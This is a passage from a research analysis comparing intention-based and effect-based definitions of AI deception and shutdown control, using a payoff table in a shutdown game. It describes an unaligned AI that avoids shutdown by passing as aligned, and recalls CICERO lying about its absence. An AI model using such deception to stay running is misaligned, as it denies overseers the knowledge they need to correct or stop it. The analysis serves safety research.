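Their own definition of deception requires an intentional act that creates a misleading impression about the AI in order to distort someone's understanding, preferences or behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. CICERO once went offline for ten minutes during a game and later told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The claim was plainly false, but it would be hard to show that it was likely to cause anyone significant harm.

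### An AI that deceives its operator but remains under control

Effect-based definitions seem better suited to control than to deception, so a developer might use shutdown instructability for control and an intention-based definition for deception. Using both can then lead to conflicting judgments about the same AI.

Suppose 90% of AIs in the shutdown game are aligned. The human gains 1 by running an aligned AI, loses 1 by running an unaligned one, and gets 0 by stopping either. The AI's payoffs are the same as in the original game. The AI always helps, and the human runs any AI that helps. The AI would stop if the human asked, perhaps because the human can cut its power.

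| | Aligned (90%) | Unaligned (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's utility if the AI always helps | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Human's utility under the honest policy | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Human's utility if the AI is shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI's utility if it always helps | 11 | 9 | 10.8 |
| AI's utility under the honest policy | 11 | −9 | 9 |
| AI's utility under the honest policy, if certain to run when unaligned | 11 | 11 | 11 |

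The AI is shutdown instructable. It is obedient because it stops if told to, and cautious because a shutdown gives the human 0. The human is vigilant because they know only that the AI helps, as every AI does. Given that information, running the AI is worth 0.8 on average and stopping it is worth 0, so they have no need to ask for a shutdown.

The AI also deceives the human whenever it is unaligned. By the 2023 definition, it intends to stay on, because a guarantee that it would run when unaligned raises the value of the honest policy from 9 to 11, above 10.8. Both players behave as they did in the original game, so the two belief conditions also hold.

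The conflict arises because vigilance depends on what the human knows, and the AI deceives by keeping them from knowing more. Carey and Everitt's claim that a cautious AI that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by deception or by withholding information is therefore too strong. Their conditions rule out only deception that makes running the AI worse on average than stopping it. If a proportion p of AIs is aligned, running one is worth 2p − 1 on average. A vigilant human would therefore ask every AI to stop if p were below one half, but above that an unaligned AI can avoid shutdown by passing as aligned.

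If deception and control are both defined by intention, the verdicts are consistent. The AI deceives the human in order to stay on, so it fails both the broad and the narrower reconstruction of shutdown compliance. A developer who defines deception by intention but control by effects has to report that the AI deceives people about whether they should stop it, and that they are nevertheless in control of it.

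The conflict would remain even if deception were also defined by its effects. Under the 2022 definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive, because the human would stop the unaligned AIs under the honest policy. That definition compares the human's decision with the one they would make if they knew the AI's type, whereas the definition of vigilance assumes they don't know it.

Whether an AI meets the definition of control also depends on how the modeller scores a shutdown. In the original game, the human loses 1 by stopping an aligned AI and gains 1 by stopping an unaligned one. With 90% of AIs aligned, a shutdown would be worth −0.8 on average, so the same AI would not be cautious and would fail the definition. The human would behave identically in both versions, which differ only in whether stopping an aligned AI counts as a loss or as a missed gain.

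Judging vigilance on what the AI knows as well would bring the definitions closer. In the 10% of cases where the AI is unaligned, it would fail, because it knows that the human would do better to stop it and the human does not ask it to stop. It would pass under the honest policy. But an AI that avoided finding out its own type would also pass, and an AI that knew far more than its operator might have no way to tell them everything that mattered.
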